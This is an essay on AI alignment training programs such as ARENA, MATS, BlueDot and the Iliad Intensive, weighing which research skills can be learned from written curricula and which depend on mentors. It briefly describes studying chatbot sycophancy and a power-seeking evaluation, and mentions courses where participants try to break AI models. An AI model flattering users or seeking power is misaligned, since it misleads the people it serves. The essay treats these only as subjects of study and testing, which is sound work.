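# What alignment training programs show about which research skills can be taught from a curriculum

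## The two kinds of program and the skills at issue

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Research on it is divided into lines of work called agendas, each with its own problems, methods and standards of success. Researchers on one agenda study the computations inside trained neural networks. Others build tests for dangerous behaviour, and some do work more like mathematics or philosophy. Several organisations now run programs to bring newcomers into the field, and the daily work differs a good deal between programs.

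An agenda is revivable if capable newcomers could take it up productively after its practitioners have left it. Suppose everyone working on one of these agendas stopped tomorrow, leaving behind papers, a code repository, and perhaps a set of exercises with solutions. Could a newcomer who is good at programming and mathematics, but has nobody to ask for help, rerun the old experiments and tell which experiment to run next?

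Training programs offer some evidence about which research agendas could be revived after being abandoned, without waiting for that to happen. Each program moves newcomers part of the way into an agenda with a known mix of written material and help from other people. If people can do something new after a course of written exercises, that ability can probably be learned from written material alone. If an ability appears only in people who have spent months working beside an experienced researcher, it may be lost when the researchers leave. Both inferences are uncertain. Courses have teaching assistants, whom someone reviving an abandoned agenda would not have, and a course may fail to teach a skill simply because nobody has tried to write it down.

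### A day in each format

An exercise-based curriculum is built around a fixed written set of problems, usually with checkable answers, that different teachers can reuse. One example is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a four-to-five-week course in London. Its call for applicants for 2026 describes most of the early days as pair programming on structured exercises, with a few short readings. After a morning lecture, participants spend the rest of the day getting code to work with a partner, with teaching assistants available to help. On one such day, they build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. Visiting researchers give talks on some evenings. At the end of each day, participants fill in a two-minute form, and ARENA uses an algorithm to look for partners who work well together based on their answers. Participants don't have to judge whether something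 is worth building, because whoever wrote the exercise has already decided that.

Other teachers reuse the material. Cohere Labs Community, a volunteer research community, ran its *AI Alignment Cohort* on ARENA's curriculum from July to September 2024. Callum McDougall, who designed that curriculum, had drawn heavily on an earlier bootcamp at Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation.

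A mentor-matched fellowship places a newcomer with an experienced researcher to do a research project under supervision. MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, is the most important example here. Its fellows spend most of an ordinary day without their mentor. According to the *Autumn 2026* program page, they can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, in a 40-hour working week. On a typical day, a fellow works on her own experiment, sends a question over Slack, and perhaps goes to a seminar or sees her research manager, a staff member who helps to get stalled projects moving. At the weekly meeting, her mentor looks at the results and discusses what to do next. One biosecurity mentor tells applicants "I will not debug code" and offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy.

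MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer program that most fellows settle their project's scope with their mentor early on. They then work towards two milestones, a research plan and a poster at the closing symposium.

Mentors differ in how much say they give fellows over the research question. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. Other mentors give fellows a short list to choose from. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, mentors and fellows can both pitch projects, and fellows get about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. A few mentors leave the choice almost entirely open. A fellow can therefore complete the program without ever choosing a research question.

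Real programs also mix the formats. ARENA ends with a guided one-week capstone project, and MATS holds workshops and seminars. *Neel Nanda's MATS Training Program 2023-24* sets out Nanda's plan for his own fellows, which began with three part-time weeks of education. About a sixth of that time was for pair programming, a third for solo coding, a third for reading and discussion, and the rest for events. The fellows would then do a two-week research sprint in pairs. If someone leaves that program a better researcher, it is hard to tell whether the education or the sprint was responsible.

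### Four skills in one small project

Problem selection means deciding that a question is worth working on and that the researcher can answer it in the time available. Suppose a newcomer with ten weeks for a project worries that chatbots flatter their users. It would take her a career to answer whether chatbots are honest. She could find out in an afternoon whether they agree more with people who type in capitals, but the answer wouldn't change what anyone does. She decides to study whether a chatbot backs down from a correct answer when the user objects.

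To measure flattery, she compares how often the chatbot changes its answer when the user objects with how often it does so when the same objection comes from a third party it has no reason to please. She needs the comparison because a chatbot that was unsure could also change its answer by treating the objection as evidence, which isn't flattery. Designing this measure takes conceptual judgment, the ability to tell whether a definition, framing or argument captures the problem it is supposed to capture.

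Building the test then takes implementation skill, the ability to build, run and debug a known method. The test needs several hundred questions with known answers, a script that asks each question, sends the objection and records both replies, and a grader that compares the replies. On the first run, the grader counts "Sorry, but it's still Canberra" as a retreat because it looks for apologies, and somebody has to find and fix that error.

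Research taste is the set of judgments that guide a project when no rule decides what to do next and feedback is slow. Problem selection is one part of it. Suppose a researcher gets the odd result that a chatbot backs down on history questions but hardly ever on arithmetic. She could add subjects, try other models, read two hundred transcripts by hand, or decide that the effect is too small to pursue. The data don't settle which option is best, and she may not find out for months whether she chose well.

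Mistakes in these skills show up differently. She would notice the broken grader within a day or two, as soon as she read some transcripts. A bad measure can go unnoticed because it still produces clean numbers and a nice chart, and possibly a publication. *Math for AI Safety*, by the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI tool for proving inequalities. The tool mishandles zero denominators because they were rare in its training examples, and better examples would help. It also returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the user intended. This second fault comes from how somebody defined the task, so improving the tool without changing that definition will not fix it.

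Employers in the field put taste near the top of what they lack. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and its write-up describes taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate: spotting promising directions, scoping projects sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance. (Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has a much more detailed account.)

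Young, an essayist who writes about learning, summarises an old dispute about whether taste is a separate skill. Herbert Simon, the Nobel laureate, thought that people learn to find good problems in the same way that they learn chess. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied art students with Jacob Getzels, thought that finding problems was distinct from solving them. The dispute matters for course design because, on Simon's view, enough well-chosen practice ought to build taste along with other skills, and a long enough exercise book might supply that practice. Young thinks people acquire taste and proficiency by similar means but can have either without the other, like a critic who cannot paint or a journeyman who depends on the master's judgement. He guesses that students acquire taste mainly from mentors, by watching how an adviser reacts to ideas and coming to react the same way. That would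 favour fellowships over courses, but he has no data on it.

### What stays off the page

Codified knowledge is written down fully enough for a competent reader to use it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that skilled people use but have not written down, or cannot. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the idea of tacit knowledge in science to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Collins's study of laser builders is the classic example.

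In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill reached seven British laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build it had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built one.

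The papers left out, among other things, the length of one wire. People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, as Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). This made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a fast change in current) stopped the laser from firing. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close, as they had seen done there. Written instructions could also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory gave the shape of its electrodes as a set of equations, which created the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found the machining impossible, but another filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

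None of this proves that people can never learn such skills from text. Collins allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and two other laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians on the later design. He also found that scientists published the early articles mostly to claim priority, and that some withheld details on purpose, which is secrecy rather than tacit knowledge. Some tacit knowledge, such as "keep that lead short", can also be written down once somebody notices it.

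A person can also write down what a skill produces without explaining the skill itself. Levine's survey includes open problems that he considers accessible to a working mathematician with no background in AI safety. Readers can work on these problems without learning how to choose good ones themselves. That could help someone restarting an agenda a lot, at least until they have worked through the list.

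People learning to build a TEA laser could easily tell when they had succeeded, because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins went on to study physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, he couldn't tell who had a working detector, because the physicists were arguing about exactly that. Implementation skill in alignment is mostly like building the laser, while conceptual judgment is closer to building the detectors. Our newcomer with her pile of papers would know if she got the old code running, but she could get the old concepts subtly wrong without any clear sign of the mistake.

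### A ladder of evidence

A program would have to produce transfer, meaning that learners can still do what it set out to teach after it ends, without help and on new material. Programs publish many kinds of figures, some of which are only weak evidence of transfer.

Satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect. High scores show that people liked the program and that it was probably well run. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomized tutorial groups to a hands-on statistics workshop or a parallel one with ready-made data. The hands-on students ended up with more knowledge and confidence, but they were no more satisfied. Only 39 students answered, but the study is enough to show that one workshop can teach more than another without satisfying students more.

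Self-ratings at least concern skill itself, but how much people feel they have learned can differ from how much they have learned. In the randomized trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt that they learned more from active sessions than from lectures, but in an earlier experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, undergraduates in active classes felt that they had learned less. ARENA has participants rate themselves out of ten before and after the course, and at the end also asks how accurate their first ratings were. This question helps with participants who misjudged their starting skill, but not with those who misjudge their skill at the end. The second mistake is more worrying for conceptual judgment, because someone who lacks it is badly placed to notice.

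Evaluators often sort training outcomes into four levels, from lowest to highest: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Evidence can be labelled at a higher level than it belongs to. *Outcomes from Indo–United States–Egypt tri-national psychiatric research training programmes* uses this scheme, but for one of its programs the entries under "learning" are four trainees' opinions of how useful their courses and written work had been, which belong under "reaction".

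A mentor's rating is the most natural evidence about taste because it comes from a second person, who has watched the fellow make months of decisions for which no answer key exists. Its value depends heavily on the mentor, though. The people MATS interviewed gave little weight to generic praise ("every professor says their students are brilliant") and a lot to an assessment from a known researcher with a calibrated sense of the field. They also said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since transfer means using a skill without help. A mentor who chose the fellow, and perhaps the project too, is also not a neutral judge.

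Graded work is better still, provided that the task is new, the learner does it alone and the marker doesn't know who took the course. It works very well for implementation skill, but for conceptual judgment only as far as competent markers agree with each other. A test on the last day is also weak evidence of what learners will be able to do a year later. The review *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, on short courses for junior ear, nose and throat surgeons, found benefits in the first six months but called the lasting effects uncertain.

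Later publications and jobs are real-world outcomes, but they also reflect time, contacts and coauthors. In *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact…*, students from a two-year program had more publications than students from a one-year program, but the groups did not differ significantly in final grades or in how many went on to graduate school. A longer program leaves more time to write papers. When a fellow publishes with a well-known mentor, the paper shows only that the two can produce one together.

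All of these figures could reflect selection effects, which are differences in outcomes that come from who was admitted or who answered rather than from the program. ARENA screens applicants with a coding test and interviews, and MATS has several stages of admission with work tests and references. People who pass these screens would often have done well anyway. This problem is especially serious for taste. If Young is right that many people show taste long before they have done much work, a fellowship could admit people who already have it and, three months later, appear to have taught it to them. Alumni surveys also depend on who chooses to respond. MATS cautions that its 2025 alumni survey was opt-in and leans heavily towards engaged and successful people, and that their views of what the program did for them are not a controlled estimate.

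The remedy is to compare participants with similar people who did not attend, ideally because a lottery kept them out. If there was no lottery, the next best comparison is with applicants who only just missed admission. In 2017 an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported null effects for boot camps and other short training for life-science PhD students. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, replied on behalf of puzzled people who run such courses. Her title asks a fair question, since a null average over many programs can hide a few good ones. But comparisons of any kind are scarce, both in alignment and elsewhere. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners’ abilities* opens with the complaint that data science courses for researchers have multiplied without robust studies of whether they work.

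## ARENA: what a coding curriculum passes on

ARENA is a good place to look for what a coding curriculum can teach because it puts its exercises online and publishes the results of its participant surveys. Its eighth course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. ARENA reports that 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. It gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, but only 35 fits, since eight people with offers couldn't come. For the seventh course, in January and February, ARENA reports about 370 applicants and 29 participants.

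Few of these people were beginners. The coding test for 7.0 was "Leetcode-style", meaning it used short programming puzzles like those in software job interviews. In the 8.0 cohort, twelve people had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. MATS has data on whether a coding test also identifies good researchers.

The first week covers neural networks and PyTorch, a software library for building them, and people with enough experience can skip it. The second covers transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. The third covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations, which are tests of what a language model can do or tends to do. In the last week, participants do a capstone project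 and attend careers talks. Anyone who gets stuck on the exercises can call a teaching assistant through Slack.

The exercises draw on Redwood's bootcamp, a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and feedback from ARENA's first cohort, according to ARENA's report on its second course.

### Checking a PPO agent

ARENA asks participants how confident they are that they could build an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. A standard practice problem is CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a simulated cart. At each step the agent receives four numbers describing the position and motion of the cart and pole, then pushes the cart left or right. It scores a point for every step the pole stays up, and the game stops at 500 points.

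The agent has two parts. The policy gives the probability of each push, and the critic predicts how many more points the agent will score. After a batch of games, the program compares the points that followed each push with the critic's prediction. The difference is the advantage, *A*, which is positive if the push turned out better than expected. Training makes pushes with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

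A few lucky games could change the policy too much, so PPO limits how much a single update can gain. Let *r* be the new probability of a push divided by its old probability. For each step, PPO maximises

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

where "clip" forces *r* into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose the old policy pushed left with probability 0.5, the new one does so with probability 0.7, and *A* is 2. Then *r* is 1.4, the first term is 2.8 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The smaller is 2.4, so the policy gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.6. If the push had gone badly and *A* were −2, the terms would be −2.8 and −2.4, and the penalty would apply in full.

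A learner who has written this function can test it on those numbers. If she forgot the clip, or wrote "max" for "min", she gets 2.8 in the first case instead of 2.4. Next she can try the whole agent on a toy game that lasts one step and always gives a reward of 1. The critic's prediction should settle at 1, and if it doesn't, she has little code to search for the fault. Then she runs CartPole. Random pushes keep the pole up for about 20 steps and a working agent reaches 500, so she can tell whether hers works without asking an expert.

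These checks aren't perfect. CartPole is easy enough that an agent with a small bug often learns it anyway, so the smaller tests are worth having. A learner can also adjust the code until it gives the right number without understanding what she changed. The transformer exercise allows a stricter check. Someone who has built GPT-2 can load OpenAI's published weights and compare the output with that of a known working copy. The two should agree to several decimal places.

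All of this can be written down. The right answer would still be 2.4 if everyone who wrote the exercises left the field. Learners can check their own work against it, as Collins's laser builders could see for themselves whether the laser fired.

### What participants report

ARENA's main evidence of learning is participants' ratings of their own skill before and after the program, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). ARENA also asks them how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. In the table, a circuit is a part of a network that does a particular job, and DQN is another reinforcement learning method.

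| Subject or task | 7.0: before and after | 8.0: before and after | Weeks alone: 7.0, 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2, 8.7 | 5.7, 8.0 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7, 7.0 | 3.7, 6.3 | 3.2, 2.4 |
| Identifying a circuit | 4.2, 8.7 | 4.3, 7.9 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0, 7.0 | 3.0, 6.0 | 3.0, 3.3 |
| Building a DQN agent | 6.1, 9.3 | 3.3, 7.9 | |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5, 9.0 | 2.9, 7.6 | |
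| Evaluations | 4.5, 7.9 | 3.7, 7.3 | 1.6, 1.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 6.4, 9.3 | 5.0, 8.1 | |

In interpretability and reinforcement learning, people felt they had gained more on the tasks than on the subject as a whole. This makes sense, because somebody who got an agent to balance a pole two weeks ago has good reason to say she could do it again. But as she learns more about reinforcement learning, she also sees more of the field that she hasn't covered.

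The two cohorts are hard to compare, though. The 8.0 participants gained more on PPO (4.7 points against 3.5), but the 7.0 participants finished higher on every line of the table. Which course taught PPO better depends on what participants meant when they rated themselves a 3 on the first day. ARENA suspects that the low starting scores in 8.0 came from doctoral researchers in other fields who were especially aware of what they didn't know. If that's right, some of the gain reflects less modest self-rating rather than new skill.

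ARENA also asked participants how accurate their first ratings were, which helps a little in judging the reported gains. In 7.0, about equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In 8.0, most said about right, a sizeable minority said too low and two said too high, which suggests that the true gains were somewhat smaller than the published ones. After the sixth course, ARENA had worried that first ratings were too high, because some participants only realized during the course how much they had lacked at the start. The bias can evidently go either way, and it can't be corrected using the averages.

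ARENA gives applicants a coding test but measures what participants learned by survey. A second test on the last day would be a big improvement, but without a comparison group it wouldn't show what the course had added, because people who passed the first test and then spent five weeks at home with the same website would have improved too. Participants also spend their days getting code to run, and the teaching assistants see whether it runs, which provides some evidence beyond the survey ratings. But participants work with a partner and can ask for help, and in the interpretability week of ARENA 8.0 some reported getting only about halfway through the material.

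The career figures are even weaker evidence about teaching. Six of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process, and ARENA attributes two of those processes to their attendance. Some alumni have gone on to work in the field. Liza Tennant, for example, took the fifth course and returned to speak at the eighth as a Google DeepMind researcher. But ARENA chooses which alumni to invite, so her career may not be typical.

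### Could they have done it alone?

The 8.0 participants estimated that learning the taught material without supervision would have taken them 9.6 weeks. This total is the sum of their estimates for subjects that the course covers in four weeks, so by their estimate the lectures, partners and assistants saved them between five and six weeks. The total was similar for earlier cohorts, at 9.4 weeks for 7.0, 10.8 for 6.0 and 9.3 for 5.0 (the last from ARENA's report on that course).

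These estimates are participants' guesses about self-study they never did, and some doubted they would have finished it. If the guesses are right, six weeks would be inconvenient but manageable for somebody hoping to restart an agenda from its papers and exercises. One participant didn't think she would have learned "even 10% of any of this" alone. Another said that ARENA hadn't been much faster than self-study, and that its main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners’ abilities* starts from the same view of data science, that making material available isn't enough to change what researchers can do.

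If participants needed motivation and a partner who expected them each morning, the text may contain everything, and a determined reader could still learn from it. But some of the knowledge is missing from the text if they needed somebody to explain what it left unclear. The comments from ARENA 8.0 point to both needs. Participants praised the assistants for going over the mathematics repeatedly, and many said that pair programming passed on skills outside the curriculum.

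ARENA's cohorts differed on whether skills or personal connections were the more valuable gain. When ARENA asked the 8.0 participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned machine learning skills and knowledge, 12 mentioned personal connections and five mentioned confidence. Among 6.0 participants, 14 mentioned connections, 13 confidence and 11 skills.

### The evaluations week

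In the fourth week, participants build tests for language models, some multiple-choice and some in which the model acts as an agent. They start from a property that a model might have and work towards a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause harm. They write a program that uses a language model to generate questions, and they learn to use Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK's AI Security Institute.

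Participants in 8.0 gave themselves a higher final rating in this subject than in those of the other two research weeks. But it was the favourite part of the curriculum for only one of them, compared with one of 27 people in 6.0 and four of 29 in 7.0. Participants often found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks, and said they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on how a strong evaluation differs from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

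One explanation is that the course has moved from building to judgment. A finished evaluation produces a number, as CartPole does, but there is no target like CartPole's 500 to show that the work is right. If a model chooses to gain power in 34% of the test questions, the learner can't tell from that number whether the questions measure power-seeking or only a preference for answers that sound decisive, even if her code is flawless. She needs someone to review her questions who is good at thinking of what else could produce the same answers.

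A more mundane explanation is that the exercises need improvement. ARENA rebuilt its agent material around Inspect for the sixth course, and for the eighth it added material on AI control, which is about limiting the damage an untrusted model can do. When exercises keep changing, there is less time to fix their flaws. But newness can't be the whole problem, because participants liked the control material.

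The two complaints about guidance should also be considered separately. Baselines and significance are textbook statistics, and an exercise on them could have an answer key. If a model gets 60% of 50 questions right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. A learner who concludes from these scores that the model is worse than one scoring 70% on a similar test has made a mistake, and she could learn why from the exercise.

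Exercises could even teach part of the difference between strong and weak evaluations. One might show learners ten evaluations with known faults, such as a grader that mistakes politeness for a change of mind, and ask them to find the faults. This would help less with a new evaluation whose fault nobody has noticed yet, which is the case a researcher restarting an agenda would face most often. Better exercises would probably resolve most of the complaints, but they would leave untaught something that looks like conceptual judgment.

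The ratings don't show how much the curriculum leaves untaught. In both 2026 cohorts, confidence in designing an evaluation rose less than confidence in the subject as a whole, which would be consistent with a week that teaches building better than design. But in both ARENA 5.0 and 6.0, confidence in design rose more. Participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material alone in 1.3 weeks, the least of any subject. ARENA takes this to mean that much of it was easy to pick up independently, but it could also mean that people feel finished sooner when they get no sign that they're wrong.

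*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes how two organisers in Finland, running their own course on ARENA's materials, expanded the threat-modelling exercise, which can't be marked automatically. ARENA allows 40 to 60 minutes for it. The organisers reversed its order and turned it into a two-hour writing workshop. Participants wrote a story in which AI makes something go horribly wrong, commented on each other's stories, revised their own, and looked for actions that could have helped. From these they worked out one to three properties of a model that would have been worth testing. The organisers had planned a further round of comments, but most participants used up the two hours before reaching it. Participants responded well to the workshop, though some wanted more interaction.

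### Other teachers, same exercises

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp is a useful case because most of it took place without the things that ARENA's participants praise. Twelve people worked through the material remotely for five weeks, about half of them part-time, and then met for a one-week project. They were spread from East Asia to the American west coast, and one teacher was online for three or four hours a day. The organisers encouraged pair programming and offered to match people up, but participants did it only a few times. Most worked through the exercises alone, with a good deal of help from language models.

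People can work through the exercises more or less alone, at least if they've passed a coding test and an interview about their commitment. The Finnish teacher found several participants very stressed, and sometimes let them drop part of the agreed workload so that they wouldn't quit. Because people reported getting lost or confused, he also wrote study tips that explained in broad terms why they were studying each part and warned them of common pitfalls. He had taken ARENA's fifth course, so he had done the exercises before he taught them. This may matter, because Collins's failed laser builders had learned from go-betweens who had never built a laser. The organisers used ARENA's measures, so their results are also self-ratings.

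Getting lost seems to be a common complaint. CAMBRIA, a three-week course for about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, uses a compressed version of ARENA. In *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, a participant who had been through several AI safety programs recommended the course wholeheartedly, but found that notebook-based learning made it easy to get caught up in implementation details and lose sight of the big picture, and hard to know what to prioritise. Participants hardly used language models during the exercises, so they had to find their own way or ask the course assistants, whom the writer thought excellent. This is one person's impression of one course, but it matches what the Finnish teacher saw on a course with a very different format.

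Others have taught the material in even less time. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* ran for two weeks in summer 2025 and used content from ARENA, including an exercise in building a small GPT-2. ARENA calls such courses "satellites". After its sixth course, ARENA decided that it would do more good by supporting satellites and people studying alone than by making small improvements to the London course. That decision makes sense if participants learn mostly from the exercises. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same exam to people who took the course in London, people who took a satellite course and people who had only the website.

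### Boot camps for biologists

The nearest controlled evidence comes from the biology study that Word was answering, *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017). It followed 294 students who began life-science PhDs at 53 American universities in autumn 2014. Of these, 48 said they had attended a boot camp or bridge program in the summer before or after their first year, and the other 246 formed the comparison group. Boot camps typically last two days to two weeks, and bridge programs four to eight weeks. Assignment to the programs was not random, but the researchers adjusted for earlier research experience and some demographic differences.

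The researchers measured skill far better than ARENA does. Each student submitted a research proposal or report they had written alone, first before the PhD and again at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists with doctorates scored each one without knowing who wrote it. They gave up to three points for each of thirteen skills, including framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls, analysing data, considering other explanations and admitting the study's limitations. Their scores agreed closely, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the skill. The researchers also checked the students' publications and surveyed the students on their confidence and sense of belonging.

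None of the 115 comparisons between the two groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Before that correction, two differences passed the usual threshold for significance with one set of adjustments and four did with the other, all in favour of students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six such differences.

Participants in such programs tend to love them anyway. Feldon and colleagues suggest that people mistake the intensity of a course for its effectiveness. They cite a study in which students who spread a statistics course over six months understood it better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. ARENA's participants seem to have noticed something similar. The six people who found ARENA 8.0 too short mostly wanted time to review what they had done and catch up if they had fallen behind, rather than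 more content.

The null result has weaknesses. By a rough calculation, a study with 48 attendees could reliably detect a single difference only if it was at least 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and correcting for 115 comparisons raises that threshold. Word points out that the programs had different aims, so the 48 may be several groups of ten or fifteen, each good at something different. She also argues that the PhD may have hidden the benefit, because students who didn't attend a boot camp learned much of the same material in their ordinary courses. But the study would probably have detected a large benefit, and for the skills the boot camps taught most often, the groups were nearly identical, with most P values between 0.7 and 0.9.

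Word's own organisation, the Carpentries, teaches researchers to code in two-day workshops, and she cites its long-term survey of 530 former learners as evidence that such courses can work. In the survey, 77% said they were more confident with the tools than before the workshop, and the share using them every day had risen by 14.5%. These are self-reports again, but Word reasonably argues that people can judge their own daily habits better than their own skill. A similar survey a year after ARENA would at least show who was still building things.

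The biology study's null result is a reason to doubt that a few intensive weeks improve research judgment, but we can learn little from it about whether they teach the kind of coding ARENA covers, such as building a PPO agent. Computer programming was part of the training for 23 of the 48 attendees, but neither the scoring of the written work nor the surveys that the article describes included a programming test. The scorers looked mainly at whether students could frame a question, design a study and see what was wrong with it. A student could have learned to write and debug code that was beyond her before, and this might not have shown in her research proposal.

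Word's argument about later learning also applies to ARENA. If ARENA's participants are right that they could have learned the material alone in 9.6 weeks, a keen applicant whom ARENA turned down could catch up in about the same time. A comparison of participants and rejected applicants two years later might therefore show no difference, even if the course had worked as intended.

In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed the same biology students for four years. Where postdocs took an active part in lab discussions, a student's odds of improving steadily were about four times as high, with wide uncertainty (95% interval 1.6 to 11.1). No measure of mentoring by the professor in charge predicted improvement. The study is observational, and labs with active postdocs may be better in other ways. Still, these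 were the skills that the boot camps had failed to improve, and the people who seemed to help were only a few years ahead of the students and regularly present. ARENA's teaching assistants are in a similar position, but only for five weeks.

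## BlueDot and the Iliad Intensive: courses in concepts and theory

ARENA's participants spend most of their time on code, which they can test by running it. Two other courses are mainly about ideas. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs online courses, taught alignment in 2024 through readings, discussion and a final project. The Iliad Intensive, which began in 2026, is a course in mathematical theory.

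### BlueDot's readings and discussions

BlueDot's March 2024 course had a preparatory week, seven weekly sessions on alignment and then four sessions in which participants worked on their own projects. Before each alignment session, participants read articles or watched videos and wrote answers to a few exercises. They then met online in a small group with a facilitator. In some sessions they acted out a scenario about advanced AI or tried to break real AI models.

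Adam Jones, who worked on the curriculum, reviewed this round and the next. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that participants especially liked "teach-swap-explain", an activity in which each person researched a topic, explained it to someone else in the group, and then discussed it with everyone. This is a harder test than reading, because people who have only half understood a topic tend to find out when they try to explain it.

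Participants rated the core readings 4.35 out of 5 on average, and half of those who answered the final survey named the group discussions as one of the most valuable parts. Some valued the discussions for making them do the reading. In the project sessions, too, people got more from having to meet a weekly goal than from comments on their work. As with ARENA, someone studying the same material alone would need another source of discipline.

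### Who rated the projects?

The projects are the best evidence of what participants could do by the end of the course. In the June 2024 round, 50% of participants submitted one, up from 36% in March and 17% in early 2023. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 56% of the June projects were high-quality, compared with 42% in March. The share of all participants who submitted a high-quality project therefore rose from 15% to 28%.

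Average project quality rose even though more people finished. It would normally fall, because some of the extra projects come from people who would otherwise have given up. BlueDot had made several changes that could explain the rise. It kept people in the same group for the project instead of reshuffling them, gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, showed them good past projects, and publicised the judging criteria earlier.

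But BlueDot also changed the judges. Staff, some facilitators and various contacts had judged earlier rounds. For June, BlueDot advertised for judges and gave applicants a short test, which was to judge a project and write feedback on it. The new judges then scored each project on a rubric. Jones gives neither the rubric nor the score that counted as high-quality, and the new judges may simply have been more generous. BlueDot could have checked this by mixing some March projects in with the June ones without telling the judges which were which.

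Even if the projects did improve, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the participants' own skill rather than the template. A template that includes the question "What would you do differently if the answer were no?" can save someone from a pointless project without teaching her to ask that question herself. But if she remembers to ask it next time, she has learned a little research taste from the template. Asking former participants to write a new proposal without the template would show whether they had learned this.

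Jones thought the proposal template had helped quite a lot with taste, which he defined as being able to tell good research ideas from bad ones. But he wrote that the course moved most people from "poor" to "okay" rather than to "good". He based this mainly on the projects, and he called BlueDot's assessment subjective. The assessment still deserves some weight, because staff who want their course to succeed have little reason to understate what it taught.

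He was much happier with what participants knew. In interviews, most could recall the gist of the main techniques, and their exercises and projects suggested the same. But participants often failed to grasp how serious catastrophic risks could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought worth working on. Jones partly blamed the session "What is AI alignment?", whose learning objectives he found unclear and whose readings got the lowest ratings.

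BlueDot considered admitting only people who already had taste, critical thinking and good writing, and teaching them the rest. It found that few applicants would qualify. Admitting only those few would also have added a selection effect to its results.

### Iliad's mathematics

Iliad is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. It admitted 16 of 40 applicants to its April 2026 Intensive, looking mainly for the mathematical expertise that comes with a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The participants met in London for four weeks, five days a week, from ten until six. Each day had its own subject, and the organisers tried various mixtures of lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises.

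The difference from ARENA is clearest on the reinforcement learning day, when students choose between two versions. In one, which follows ARENA's introductory day, they program agents to navigate a small grid. In the other, they prove why such programs work. They derive the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a situation to the values of the situations that could follow it, and show that a standard procedure for improving an agent's behaviour converges.

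About 20 people helped to write the materials, which Iliad has published. They include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. Besides introductory days on alignment, learning theory and programming, they cover a wide range of agendas:

| Agenda | What students study |
|---|---|
| Reward learning | How to infer what people want from the choices they make |
| Singular learning theory | How learning changes when many settings of a network's weights amount to the same simpler network |
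| Training dynamics | Why training favours simple solutions, and why some abilities appear suddenly |
| Data attribution | Which training examples cause which behaviour |
| Mechanistic interpretability | How to find features and circuits in a trained network, and what critics say about the methods |
| Computational mechanics | What a network should represent internally if it predicts a random process well |
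| Natural latents | When different minds can be expected to form the same concepts |
| Idealised agency | AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and the axioms behind utility functions |
| Agent foundations | How an agent could reason about itself, its successors and mathematics it hasn't yet proved |
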